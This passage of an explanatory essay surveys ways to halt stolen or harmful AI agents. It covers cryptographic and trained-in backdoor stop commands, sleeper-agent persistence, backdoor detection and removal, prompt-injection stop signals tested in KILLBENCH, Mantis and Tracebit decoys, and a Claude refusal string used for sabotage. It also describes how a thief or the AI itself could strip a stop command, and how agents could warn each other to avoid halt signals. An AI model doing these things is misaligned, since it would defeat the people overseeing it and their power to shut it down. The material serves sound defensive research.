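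The construction is still far from a stop command for a chatbot. It covers networks with a single hidden layer and flips a yes-or-no answer. Developers of large models train the weights that start out random, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the hidden pattern could survive that training. The construction also loses the main advantage of signatures, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

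Aaronson said in his talk that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa had pointed out "technical issues" with the 2022 paper, but he didn't say what the issues were. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes one of them and thanks Christ and Gunn for it. The paper measures a backdoor's strength by comparing what its key can do with the best an outsider can do efficiently without the key. A strength above one means that the key gives its holder a power nobody else has. The cosine construction has a strength below one, so an outsider can outperform the key holder. The proof of undetectability still holds, but the construction wouldn't work as a stop command, because outsiders could flip the model's output at least as well as the developer.

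Bogdanov and colleagues offer a construction without this flaw. It works on deep networks, and the backdoored and honest models are so statistically similar that even someone with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The key holder's advantage over outsiders grows exponentially with how much the first layer compresses the input. The construction requires that the first layer be random and stay frozen, that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a fixed range. It is also unsuitable for a stop command, which has to change the output completely, because the key lets its holder change an input a great deal while the output hardly changes.

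Kalavasis and colleagues hide the checking circuit by scrambling the whole model. They turn the trained network into a logic circuit, apply indistinguishability obfuscation, and turn the result back into a network. The obfuscated network behaves exactly as the original does, but someone who reads it can't work out how. A signature checker inside it would be hidden, and no one could forge the signatures it accepts. The researchers extend the method to language models by also assuming that messages can be hidden inside ordinary-looking text.

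The proof requires honest developers to obfuscate their models too, since otherwise the obfuscation itself would be suspicious. The larger obstacle is the amount of computation required. Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as "far from practical", and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own work purely theoretical.

| Construction | Models it covers | Hidden from someone who reads the weights? | Could someone who saw it used make a new trigger? |
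|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any | No | No |
| Doctored random numbers (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer of random features | Yes | Yes |
| Obfuscated checker (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any that the developer obfuscates | Yes | No |
| Frozen random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Some deep networks | Yes | Yes, by subtraction |

A developer who wants a stop command has an easier task than an attacker in one respect, because the developer doesn't need to hide that the backdoor exists. It would be enough if a thief who knew about the checking circuit could not separate it from the rest of the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that obfuscation might make a backdoor harder to remove without wrecking the classifier, but they didn't prove it.

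All four constructions need someone to write the backdoor into the weights or rig the random numbers. Teaching the model its stop command with training examples would be far more convenient, and nearly everyone who plants backdoors in language models uses this method. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that it can't give cryptographic protection. If a model can learn to recognize triggers from a set of labelled examples, someone else with an equally large set can run the same training and learn the same rule.

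Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form that each depended on a secret key. Both the model and the defender learned the rule when the key was a single secret position, but did no better than chance when the key was fully random, as real cryptography requires. Signed stop orders fall under the fully random case, so a developer can't expect to teach a model to check signatures by showing it signed and unsigned orders.

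The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers. If a stolen model has one fixed stop phrase that has never been used, the thief has no such examples. A developer could therefore plant a phrase through ordinary training and hope that nobody discovers it, but the command would have the weaknesses of a password, and its first use would reveal it.

### How long backdoors last in language models

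In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known test of whether a backdoor survives later training. They trained models to behave harmfully only when a trigger appeared, then tried to train the behaviour away. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could persist through training on approved answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour more successfully.

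Although this result is alarming because of the risk of sabotage, it is encouraging for anyone who wants a stop command to last. A developer could keep updating the model without erasing the command, and a model that recognises its trigger more precisely should halt by accident less often.

In theory, a developer could also prevent training from changing the model at all. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that does exactly the same thing and has this protection. The conversion adds enough redundancy that changing any single weight doesn't affect the output. Training works by measuring the effect of small changes to each weight, so it leaves every weight as it is. But the developer couldn't update such a model either, and a thief who noticed that training did nothing would have a good reason to look for the cause.

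Since *Sleeper Agents*, researchers have become better at finding and removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the results of a Microsoft scanner that relies on models memorising some of their training examples. The scanner extracts memorised text, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them as possible triggers. It detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

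The scanner is mainly designed for fixed triggers and may miss those that vary. A stop command that uses a fixed phrase is easy to plant by training, but such scanners look for fixed phrases. Signed orders are different every time and would be much harder to find by scanning, but training can't plant the rule that checks them.

Finding a trigger's exact wording is harder than finding its general subject. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, whose trigger is a tag containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. A thief might learn enough from such a result to block a whole group of related inputs. A stop phrase made of unrelated words should give away less, because phrases similar to it have no common subject.

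A backdoor can also be hard to detect while it is operating. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, an open-weight model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during its initial training. Nine tokens of Latin make the model switch from English to French. The paper found that the signal crosses the middle layers in a form separate from the model's normal representation of which language it is using. A tool that monitored those layers for signs of French would detect English until late in the calculation.

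Someone who knows the trigger can try to remove the backdoor. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) studies how to edit a model's weights so that it answers a prompt containing a known trigger as if the trigger weren't there, while its other answers stay the same. Every public use of a fixed stop phrase would give a thief the trigger that this method requires.

A thief may not even need to find the trigger to remove a stop command. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) observes that different backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model. In its method, the defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, which can also suppress the unknown backdoor. A thief who suspected a stop command could try the same method.

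This weakens the natural precaution of planting several commands in the hope that one survives. In the interview with Filan, Aaronson joked about a story in which rogue AIs have to hunt down seven shutdown keys and miss the last one. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which several triggers coexisted in one model and persisted through further training. But if all the commands rely on the same internal mechanism, a thief may be able to disable them all at once.

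### Backdoors planted for good reasons

Developers have used backdoors for their own protection since at least 2018, when Adi and colleagues proposed them as marks of ownership. The owner trains a model to give a particular answer to a secret input. If a rival's model gives the same answer, it probably derives from the owner's. The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues could do this with much stronger guarantees. The owner reveals the key, and anyone can check it by confirming that the model's outputs on two inputs nearly match. An ownership mark is less demanding than a stop command because it only has to produce a recognisable answer, and the owner can choose when to test it.

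Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which can weaken its training to refuse harmful requests. In 2024 Wang and colleagues used a backdoor to address this. Their method, BackdoorAlign, ties refusal to a secret trigger, so the company can restore the refusals after the customer's training. This works because the company still runs the model and can add the trigger itself. If the model were stolen, the company would first have to find a way to get the trigger to it.

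In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several such uses in four open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They taught each model to respond to a trigger by refusing harmful requests, unlocking restricted answers, changing its style or identifying itself. Training took a few minutes and used 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without, though 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough for some models. On average, the models showed the trained behaviour 97% of the time with the trigger and less than 2% of the time without it.

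Both figures need to be better for an off switch. If a developer sent a stop command to 1,000 stolen copies and 97% obeyed, 30 would keep running. An accidental activation rate of even 1% would be a nuisance in a style setting, but in an off switch it would halt a working model once in every hundred requests. The refusal backdoor, the closest of the four to a stop command, worked every time in all four models. But abandoning a long task halfway through is a bigger step than refusing one request, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor could make a model do it.

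In tests, the backdoors often survived fine-tuning on general instructions, but fine-tuning on computer code could weaken them, and in some models the safety backdoor was more fragile than the others. Backdoors that failed mostly just stopped responding to their triggers. This is safe for a style setting but dangerous for a stop command, because the developer would discover the failure only in an emergency. A thief who wanted a hacking tool might train the model further on code anyway, and could weaken the stop command without knowing it existed.

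Aaronson's idea has also prompted direct experiments, including Williams and colleagues' *Password-Activated Shutdown Protocols for Misaligned Frontier Agents*, which a commenter mentioned below his talk.

### Why an undetectable command may still be removable

Even a perfectly hidden stop command could be removed. Aaronson raised this objection to his own proposal. In *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Vafa (2026) makes the same point about malicious backdoors, recommending that defenders remove them even if they can't detect them.

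*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a mathematical version of this and compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Vafa's lecture illustrates the method with a calculator that gets most sums right but may have been rigged to get 595 + 1,431 wrong. You pick a random number, say 200, add it to the first figure and subtract it from the second. The calculator now has to work out 795 + 1,231, which has the same answer, 2,026, and which the saboteur had no reason to rig. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer gives the right result without anyone finding out whether the original sum was rigged.

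The trick works because addition has a known structure, which lets you swap one question for another with the same answer. The 2024 proofs cover tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple functions such as shallow decision trees. Writing and programming have no such known structure, so the proofs don't show how to clean a language model.

A thief could still have another program reword every input before the model reads it. This would break a signature, since changing even one character makes it invalid. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues considered a similar defence for numerical inputs, which adds random noise and averages the model's answers. They found that it works only when the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes, and that an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can build in enough redundancy to overcome the defence.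 More noise also makes the model less accurate.

Rewording the input also makes a stolen model less useful. An agent that writes software needs file names, error messages and code exactly as they are, so rewording them will break its work. If the thief exempts those parts of the input, a signed order could arrive in one of them. A thief whose model only writes essays would lose much less usefulness by rewording everything.

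A thief could also throw out inputs that look like stop orders instead of rewording them. Filan pointed out in the interview that a bizarre trigger makes this easy, because a filter can block anything bizarre. He suggested borrowing a method that Aaronson had designed for OpenAI to mark text written by its models. A secret function gives every run of five tokens a score between 0 and 1, and when several words would do, the model tends to pick the one that scores higher. The text reads normally, but its total score is too high to be chance. A model could treat any text with such a score as an order to stop, and a filter without the secret function could not tell that text from ordinary prose.

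Aaronson liked the idea but saw two difficulties. An AI might find the part of itself that calculates the scores and remove it. He also had a way to run the function in software wrapped around a model, but not inside its weights. Unlike a signature checker, the part that calculates the scores would contain the secret itself, so a thief who extracted it could write stop orders for every other copy. The mark would also be lost if the thief translated or paraphrased the text.

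Filters can also work on the model's output, like the program that Aaronson imagined an AI wrapping around itself to block shutdown commands. Such a filter would easily catch the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, because a simple program can recognise gibberish, delete the last input and try again. It may also be possible to detect the trigger inside the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites research in which simple detectors used the internal activity of experimental sleeper agents to identify when the models were about to misbehave. The detectors scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is guesswork, and some were built without any knowledge of the trigger. A thief might be able to build a similar detector for a model that is about to stop.

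Aaronson replied in the 2023 interview that the hidden behaviour should be something the AI might do anyway in its normal work. For example, an agent could respond to the stop command by asking its operator for confirmation or by reporting that its task was finished. A filter that blocked those responses would also interfere with ordinary work. But such responses make the stop less certain, because an operator who wants the agent to continue can give the confirmation or assign the task again.

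The most thorough way to get rid of a stop command is to train a new model to imitate the original's answers to a large number of ordinary questions. A thief, or the AI itself, could do this without knowing what the command was or where it was hidden. The command would not be among the questions, so nothing in the training data would teach the new model to obey it. Aaronson noted that an AI attempting this would face its own alignment problem, because it would have to make sure that its successor shared its goals. That might deter an AI with goals to protect, but the main deterrent for a human thief who only wants a useful tool would be the expense.

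Aaronson therefore posed the research problem of how to define, and then build, a backdoor whose removal would damage the model's abilities so badly that the model would rather keep it. Any change to a model has side effects, so the definition must specify which kinds of change count and how much lost ability is too much. Removal can never cost more than training a new model from scratch, which always gets rid of the command. For a frontier model, that cost would still be a formidable barrier, since a thief who could afford it would have had little need to steal the model. The commands that developers can plant today give far less protection. Li and colleagues found that a little extra training on code weakened some of theirs.

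## Can outsiders halt an AI agent through what it reads?

Stop commands have to be planted in advance, so they can't help someone who controls only what an agent reads, as Hugging Face did in July. Most people who face a harmful agent will be in a similar position, whether they run a shop, a university directory or a discussion forum.

Prompt injection lets a web page hijack an AI agent with a sentence telling it to forward its user's email. A stop signal exploits the same weakness to halt the agent. It works only if the agent follows the page instead of its operator. The page's owner can rarely test the signal on that agent beforehand.

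### Decoys that catch hacking agents

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, an early defence of this kind against agents that carry out cyberattacks. Mantis equips a computer with decoys such as a file server that lets anyone log in or a login page with a well-known flaw. Hacking agents tend to try the easiest target first, so they attack the decoy. Once an agent has broken in, Mantis adds an instruction to the decoy's next reply, formatted so that a person viewing the reply on a screen won't see it.

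The instruction can send the agent into a fake file system that creates new folders as fast as the agent opens them, wasting its operator's time and money. It can also get the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. The researchers found that instructions that seemed to help the agent with its attack worked better than ones that told it to disregard its orders. A stop signal can't easily be made to seem helpful, because it has to make the agent give up.

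Pasquini and colleagues tested three publicly available hacking agents, running on 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three practice machines. Without Mantis, most combinations of agent and machine resulted in a break-in at least nine times out of ten. With Mantis, the agents succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the defence worked as intended in about 95% of runs. The website that supplied the machines rated all three "very easy". The researchers chose easy machines because an agent that can quickly find a real weakness has less need of a decoy. When Mantis failed, it was mainly because the agent's attack on the decoy failed and the agent moved on without receiving the instruction.

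An agent lost in an endless file system keeps running, although none of the tested agents turned back. Taking over the attacker's machine would go further, but it raises legal problems, and a careful attacker can run the agent on an isolated machine with little worth seizing. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky) proposes similar decoys that expose agents or trap them in loops. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports a more recent method that works without persuading the model. The security firm NebuSec built decoys for ARTEX, a hacking agent that criminals also use, and six of the decoys ran NebuSec's code inside the agent's software container in 33 of 36 laboratory runs. An attacker can limit the damage from this method too by isolating the agent.

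### How KILLBENCH tests a stop signal

In KILLBENCH, Lee and colleagues set a stricter test than disrupting the agent. When an agent partway through a harmful task reads a signal, it has to stop and stay stopped.

The benchmark has 550 harmful tasks on seven imitation websites. Of these, 250 are based on requests from an earlier benchmark, SafeArena, and involve bias, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity or misinformation. The other 300 are milder and involve collecting people's contact details, writing socially divisive material or scanning a site for security flaws. The researchers reworded every request in ten jailbreak styles because models often refused the blunt versions before opening the page with the signal. Another 250 harmless tasks from SafeArena test how the same signals affect agents doing ordinary tasks.

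The researchers tested four agent configurations. The default agent read pages as text, while a multimodal agent also used images. A "bypass" agent had standing instructions to ignore any text on a page meant to halt it. An "uncensored" agent ran on an open-weight Qwen model with its refusal training removed. The researchers ran the first three configurations on each of four models (GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6), so with the uncensored agent there were 13 combinations.

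They tried four kinds of signal:

- The injected order poses as a message from the platform running the agent, and says that a safety check has cancelled the task.
- The legal warning is a notice in ordinary prose that bans automated visitors and cites computer-misuse laws.
- The optimised suffix is a string of mostly meaningless tokens. The researchers computed it from the gradients of a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make refusal more likely.
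- The learned text came out of an automated search. One language model drafted candidates, a program tried them on agents, and 100 that had worked at least once went into a longer contest that picked the best all-round performer. The search used different models from the final tests.

Each signal appeared on the second page that the agent opened, so every agent that had not already refused was sure to see it.

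Some agents refuse a harmful task on their own, and these refusals shouldn't be counted as an effect of the signal. Without a signal, GPT-5.2 completed 37.8% of the harmful tasks and Gemma 4 completed 99.5%. Lee and colleagues therefore report a conditional halt rate, which is the percentage of agents that stop at the signal among those still working when they reach it. If 40 of 100 agents refuse at the start and 30 more stop on reading the signal, the rate is 30 ÷ (100 − 40), or 50%.

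An agent counts towards the halt rate only if it does no more of the harmful task after reading the signal. The software around the agent tries again up to three times after a refusal, and an agent that resumes the task on any of these tries counts as not having halted.

### Which signals worked, and on which agents

Averaged over the 13 combinations, the learned text halted 47.1% of agents, the injected order 46.3%, the legal warning 22.6% and the optimised suffix 3.7%. The learned text had the highest single rate, 98.1%, on a multimodal agent running Grok-4.3. The injected order, which was handwritten, reached 96.6% on the default GPT-5.2 agent, so an elaborate search isn't always necessary.

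The averages conceal large differences between agents. This table gives the conditional halt rates for the two strongest signals.

| Agent | Learned text | Injected order |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 56.8% | 62.9% |
| Multimodal | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| Uncensored | 39.5% | 36.4% |
| Bypass (told to ignore such signals) | 16.4% | 7.7% |

The bypass result is the most damaging to the idea because an operator can add such an instruction in a few lines of text, and a criminal who has heard of stop signals has a strong reason to do so.

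The result for the uncensored agent is more hopeful. Criminals may well prefer such models, and this one never refused a harmful task unprompted, yet the two strongest signals still halted more than a third of its runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing the refusals changed how the model treats users' requests but not its tendency to follow official-looking text on a page. The legal warning, however, depends on a model's tendency to obey the law, and halted just 0.16% of the uncensored agent's runs, compared with 73.5% for the default GPT-5.2 agent.

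The choice of model mattered about as much. Across all signals and configurations, GPT-5.2 halted 46.2% of the time and Gemma 4 only 8.9%. A website owner can't choose which model visits. The jailbreak style made much less difference, with average halt rates between 26.4% and 33.9%.

The optimised suffix is the closest of the four to a classic adversarial example, and it rarely worked. Even on Llama-3.1-8B, in the exact setting the researchers had optimised it for, it halted only 14% of agents. The rate fell to 3% on another model and to 2.4% in the more toxic scenarios. Ordinary websites make the suffix even less reliable, because each agent's software converts pages into text differently and puts different material in front of it. A signal that works through its meaning survives these changes better than one that depends on exact tokens.

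Lee and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They ran each combination only once, so the figures come without margins of error. They counted whether agents stopped but did not check whether the harm had occurred, partly because a signal can confuse an agent without halting it. The tests cover web browsing, but the agents in the July intrusion were breaking into servers. Stronger models have also appeared since the tests. GPT-5.2, for example, is older than GPT-5.6, which took part in that intrusion.

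### What happens to harmless agents

An AI agent helping an ordinary shopper reads the same pages as one working for a thief. Lee and colleagues ran the 250 harmless tasks with GPT-5.2, first with no signal and then with each of the four signals.

| Signal | Harmful tasks halted | Harmless tasks completed | Cost per kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.66% | – |
| Learned text | 49.96% | 22.00% | 1.13 |
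| Injected order | 52.90% | 0.80% | 1.47 |
| Legal warning | 31.88% | 1.60% | 2.42 |
| Optimised suffix | 6.12% | 48.39% | 4.95 |

The halt rates here are shares of all the harmful tasks, including those that GPT-5.2 refused before it saw a signal. "Cost per kill" is the harmless success lost for each percentage point of harmful tasks halted. For the learned text,

$$\frac{78.66 - 22.00}{49.96} = \frac{56.66}{49.96} \approx 1.13$$

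This is the best of the four figures, but the trade-off is still poor. The figure also assumes that harmful and harmless agents are equally common. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a site and ten of them are harmful. The learned text would stop about five of the ten. Of the 990 harmless agents, about 779 would finish their tasks without the text but only 218 would finish with it, so the site's owner would block about 561 legitimate tasks to stop five harmful agents.

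Lee and colleagues think the learned text works better than the injected order because it leads a model to judge its task illegitimate, while the order only tells it to stop. That may be part of the explanation, but the best-performing text tells the agent to refuse whatever the user has asked for, so it gives a model no way to distinguish a thief from a shopper. The researchers propose searching for signals that depend on the agent's task, and penalising candidates that stop harmless agents. Nobody has yet shown that such a signal would work, and a criminal could lie to the agent about the task's purpose.

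Choosing where to place signals is an easier way to be selective. Lee and colleagues suggest putting them only where the harm is concentrated, such as on payment pages or in tools for exporting data in bulk. Mantis is more selective still, because an agent receives the instruction only after breaking into a decoy.

The security company Tracebit has applied this approach to cloud accounts. It sells "canaries", which are fake passwords and other decoys that raise an alarm when someone accesses them. In July 2026 it added what it calls a context bomb, a short text meant to trigger a model's safety training. Examples include a request for help with a biological weapon or, for models from Chinese developers, a reference to the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, according to Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026). The agent reads this text along with the fake password and often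 refuses to continue.

Tracebit's *Context bombs* reports 152 simulated attacks using five leading models. Planting one such text in a decoy cut the share of attacks that took over the whole account from 36% to 1%. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable attacker in the test, gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it. These are a vendor's tests of its own product, but they suggest that a signal can be powerful when placed where legitimate users have little reason to look. Some legitimate users will still look there, though. For example, a company's own agent might open the decoy while checking the account for exposed passwords, and it would then stop too.

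Tracebit took the idea from malware authors, who were already using it against defenders. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes spyware that opens with text about nuclear and biological weapons, apparently to make AI scanners refuse to read further. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* points out that a scanner will let the file through if it treats "no answer" as "nothing found".

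A company that runs its own agents can use decoys more reliably, because software can watch for them and stop the agent without relying on the model to comply. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) describes such a system.

### Stopping hundreds of agents at once

Even a very high halt rate may not be enough against a large group of agents. Suppose 700 agents are running, about as many as the independent evaluator METR found had joined the July attack on Hugging Face. All of them read a signal, and each has a 98% chance of stopping, roughly the best result in KILLBENCH. On average, 700 × 0.02 = 14 of them will carry on. If each agent's response is independent of the others, the chance that all 700 stop is

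$$0.98^{700} \approx 0.0000007$$

or less than one in a million. To have an even chance of stopping them all, the defender would need each agent to obey about 99.9% of the time. The survivors might be able to finish the attack by themselves, or start new copies.

Real agents probably wouldn't respond independently. Copies of one model have identical weights, so copies that read the same signal after similar instructions carry out nearly the same calculation. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so copies differ a little, but an operator can reduce the randomness. The largest differences in KILLBENCH came from the choice of model and the operator's standing instructions, and every agent in a fleet may share both.

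In the extreme case, all the copies do the same thing. There is then a 98% chance that all 700 stop and a 2% chance that none do. The average number still running is 14, as before, but the actual number is always either 0 or 700. This is much better for a defender who needs every agent to stop, and much worse for one who could have coped with a few still running. The 98% is also an average over many tasks. A fleet working on a single task might be among the exceptions, and the defender would have no way of knowing in advance.

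Agents that communicate could respond even more alike to a stop signal. OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another during the July incident, and an agent that recognised a stop signal could warn the others to avoid the page containing it. KILLBENCH does not measure this because it scores one agent at a time.

Using several different signals may help. If two signals each stop 98% of agents and their failures are unrelated, 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of agents will ignore both, and the chance of stopping all 700 rises to about 76%. Tracebit similarly uses different forbidden subjects for different families of models, since a defender doesn't know which model is attacking. But the failures will often be related. A standing instruction to ignore halt messages works against every signal that a model recognises as a halt message, and a program that removes hidden text from web pages would remove both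 signals.

### The test string that stopped Claude

For a few months in early 2026, anyone could stop an agent running on Anthropic's Claude models by placing a publicly documented string of characters where the agent would read it, though nobody had designed the string as a kill switch.

Starting with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's service could cut off an answer partway through if a classifier, a program that checks text, detected a violation of Anthropic's policies. The customer's software received a "refusal" code but no explanation. *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, gave developers a special string that always produced a refusal, so that they could test whether their products coped without writing a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules. Antivirus companies provide a harmless test file for a similar reason.

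After one refusal, Claude would refuse every later message in the conversation until the developer removed the text that triggered it or started a new conversation. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that a single copy of the text in a stored conversation could disable a product until someone found it.

The blogger Aphyr, who was receiving a lot of spam written by language models, added the string to every page of a personal site. Claude then paused the chat when Aphyr asked about one of the pages. But Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, so a newly added string could take days to have any effect. In Aphyr's tests, Claude also ignored the string in ordinary paragraphs and reacted only when it was marked as code. By 13 February the string had spread to another personal site, which displayed it in a post called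 *of agents and refusals* (2026).

Other people used the string for sabotage. *The Refusal String Attack*, a post published under the name of an AI agent called tom, describes how someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia discussion page with a comment about testing "the claude killswitch". The agent ran on Claude and fetched the page on a schedule, and its session ended every time. It took twelve hours to find the cause. There was no error message, and the logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, so the agent seemed to have been misbehaving.

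Wrongdoers could also use the string to avoid inspection. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* gives the example of a company that uses Claude to assess documents or source code. Someone who hid the string in a footer or a comment could end the assessment before any checks had run, and carelessly written software might record the assessment as complete. Frichette lists malware that has used the technique.

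People who ran agents responded by filtering out the string. After the Wikipedia incident, a change submitted to NanoClaw, the software that ran the agent, replaced the string with a harmless placeholder before the model could read it. Clawdbot, another program for running agents, had similar code, according to Traces. Sublime Security, an email security company, wrote a rule on 5 February to flag messages that contained the string, and gives the code in *Anthropic Magic String in HTML* (2026). By May 2026, Anthropic had changed its service so that the string no longer worked, and its current *Handle streaming refusals* doesn't mention the string.

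### Why stop signals wear out

While it lasted, the test string had better compliance than anything in KILLBENCH, but it was not durable, partly because of its own strengths. It always worked because Anthropic's service recognised one exact sequence of characters, which a filter could find with one line of code. It also stopped legitimate agents as readily as harmful ones, which gave Anthropic's customers a reason to install filters and Anthropic a reason to remove the string.

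Someone running a criminal hacking agent has a strong motive to look up known stop signals and filter them out, while someone using an assistant to compare prices may never have heard of them. As a signal becomes better known, it may therefore stop fewer of the agents it was meant for but still stop harmless ones. Keeping a signal secret would delay this only until its first use.

The string also depended on Anthropic's continued support. It probably worked through the classifiers around the model rather than the model's weights, which would explain how Anthropic could disable it without customers doing anything. If so, it would not have stopped a stolen copy of Claude running without those classifiers. It was no use against other companies' models.

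Context bombs should be harder for a developer to disable, because they have no fixed wording to filter and they rely on refusals that developers want to preserve, such as refusals to help with biological weapons. A developer could still train a model to recognise that a forbidden request in a stolen file did not come from its user, and to carry on working. Tracebit concedes that an attacker who expects the technique can strip out the text first or use a model without the relevant safety training. It recommends using context bombs alongside its alarms, which work whatever the model does.

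Ordinary product improvements can weaken these signals too. Anthropic's current documentation advises customers to automatically retry refused requests on another Claude model, so that users don't see a refusal. This helps people whose innocent requests set off a classifier. But an attacker's software could also retry when a context bomb causes a refusal, and the attack would continue unless the second model also refused.

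In October, Tracebit tested nine traps on seven newer models, this time aiming mainly to slow agents down or mislead them. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* reports that OpenAI's Astra took nearly nine times as long when it faced all nine traps, and achieved fewer than half as many objectives. One trap was a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys. It led some agents to stop early, but Astra reached its objectives sooner with the report than without it. A trap that only slows an agent down can still be useful, because it gives people time to cut off the agent's access.

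Lee and colleagues expect defenders to need a library of signals, updated as models change. The companies that deliver web pages for many sites could insert the latest signals automatically, much as antivirus firms distribute updates. The researchers still regard this as a stopgap and would prefer an authenticated channel through which a website could state rules that agents would have to obey. Developers would no longer need to leave a weakness open for website owners to use. However, they would have to build the channel into their agents, and anyone running an open-weight model could leave it out.

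## Will more capable models still have weaknesses to exploit?

Most stop signals exploit a mistake, such as a model's tendency to follow instructions on a web page. If models stop making such mistakes as they improve, the signals will fail against the systems that people most need to stop. The board game Go offers a partial test, because Go programs have played far better than any human for years.

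### How a poor player beats a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each can capture the other's stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It picks moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

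The researchers trained an adversary program in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where KataGo needs more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

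The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo misjudges these rings so badly that it typically gives itself more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this flaw before, though people had used KataGo since 2019.

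Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and could win even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since beaten several leading Go programs in the same way. A weakness that takes a lot of computing to find can therefore be easy to exploit afterwards, even for someone with no access to the system.

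### Three defences that failed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest version, even when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

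*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was more of this training, which later versions of KataGo had received. The second was to train KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings.

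| Defence | Games the best new attack won at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against an adversary | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

All three attacks still used rings, although people can easily teach a novice to defend against them. The defences did make attacks harder. For example, one new adversary used less than 5% of the defended program's computing and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

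Tseng and colleagues had expected robustness to be easy to achieve in Go, because an attacker can make only legal moves and resisting attacks makes a program a better player. Image classifiers, by contrast, have often become less accurate when made more robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites a leading defence from 2022 that classified 84% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 91% for the best undefended model.

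The Go experiments also give a reason to be cautious about relying on stop signals. Training a program to resist one fixed attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. A stop signal that stays the same is a fixed attack, so a developer who has a copy of it can probably train a model to ignore it with little computing.

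### Could a superintelligence have an Achilles heel?

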